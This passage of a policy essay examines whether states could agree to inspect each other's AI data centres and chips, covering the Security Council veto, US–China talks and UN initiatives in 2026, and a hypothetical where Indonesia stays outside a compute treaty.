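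The United States and China might still agree to inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did for missiles, because each would learn about its main rival. They have less to gain from admitting an inspector from Malaysia, which has no comparable data centres for them to inspect, so equal terms for every member are less likely.

The veto makes the inequality worse, because either country could block a resolution that compelled it to open a data centre. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member can also protect other states, as Russia did for North Korea. The Council could therefore compel only states that no permanent member protects, and governments that might become targets would have a reason to oppose any Council role in the treaty.

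### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that month, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

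The channel was not yet working when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It does not mention inspection, chips or compute.

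Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An oral understanding with no announced means of checking it is weak evidence that the two governments would accept inspectors.

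Compute was mainly a source of friction. Days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Trump said both leaders wanted regulation. However, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

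Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to protect technology supply chains, is the closest thing to a suppliers' group for compute. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protect "sensitive technologies" and reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce their respective policies. It also proposes working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Its definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to include AI chips, but it does not name chips or compute and has no inspection clause.

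The members could use this declaration to set a condition of supply, since Japan and South Korea make essential parts and equipment. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of lithography machines, was expected to sign a week later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. But a group formed largely to reduce dependence on China would be a poor start for a treaty that needs China. In response to the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

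The United Nations came closer to discussing inspection on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an international institution able to "enable verification" and to convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). That wording does not specify what would be verified, and the thresholds concern what models can do, not how much compute they use. The call is not binding. Singapore's prime minister endorsed it, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

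On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework, with independent oversight, to be created within a year to manage AI risks (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither report mentions access to data centres or counts of chips. A year would be very fast by UN standards. The UN has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, and there is still no treaty on them.

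The Council seems hesitant to take the lead, and far from ordering a government to admit inspectors. When it discussed AI in September, many members said its work should not intrude on that of other UN agencies, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

### If Indonesia stays outside

Suppose the United States, China, Singapore and Malaysia have joined a compute treaty and Indonesia has not. The Singapore company still rents its two linked sites to the Chinese developer.

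The members can do a good deal without Indonesia. Malaysia can forbid its site to connect to any site that inspectors are not allowed to enter. Singapore can order the company to report on its Indonesian chips, and China can forbid the developer to rent them. If Malaysia cut the link but the other two states did nothing, the developer could continue in Indonesia, but with half the chips its training run would take twice as long. All these measures depend on the companies involved being from member states. They would fail if the Singapore company sold its Indonesian site to an Indonesian firm that rented it to an Indonesian developer.

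Members could still put pressure on the new owner by refusing to sell it chips or repair its old ones until Indonesia admitted inspectors to the room holding the 500 chips. This would have little effect for the first year or two, while those chips were still fast enough to be useful. Members could instead ask for access to every large data centre in the country, as nuclear suppliers eventually did, but Indonesia would be more likely to refuse. A sensible compromise would be to accept access to the single room for the existing chips and require wider access before selling Indonesia enough new ones for a much larger cluster.

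The Security Council would have to find that the site threatened international peace, which is implausible when it holds 500 of some 20 million chips. The Council would be more likely to pass a general rule. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, regardless of which treaties it had signed. A similar resolution could require Indonesia to keep a register of large clusters and license chip exports. It would not give foreign inspectors a right to enter, and some governments would object to the Council making laws for everyone, as some did in 2004.

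An attack on the data centre would be unlawful and would destroy hardware that the owner could replace. Broad sanctions would be easier to defend legally, but Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and members that need it for batteries and steel might not maintain them for long.

Indonesia's government might also ask whether inspectors could visit a data centre in Texas or Guizhou on the same terms. If they could, Indonesia would find it harder to justify refusing them access to one room. If the United States and China had only made voluntary offers, Indonesia could reasonably propose its own and exclude this site.
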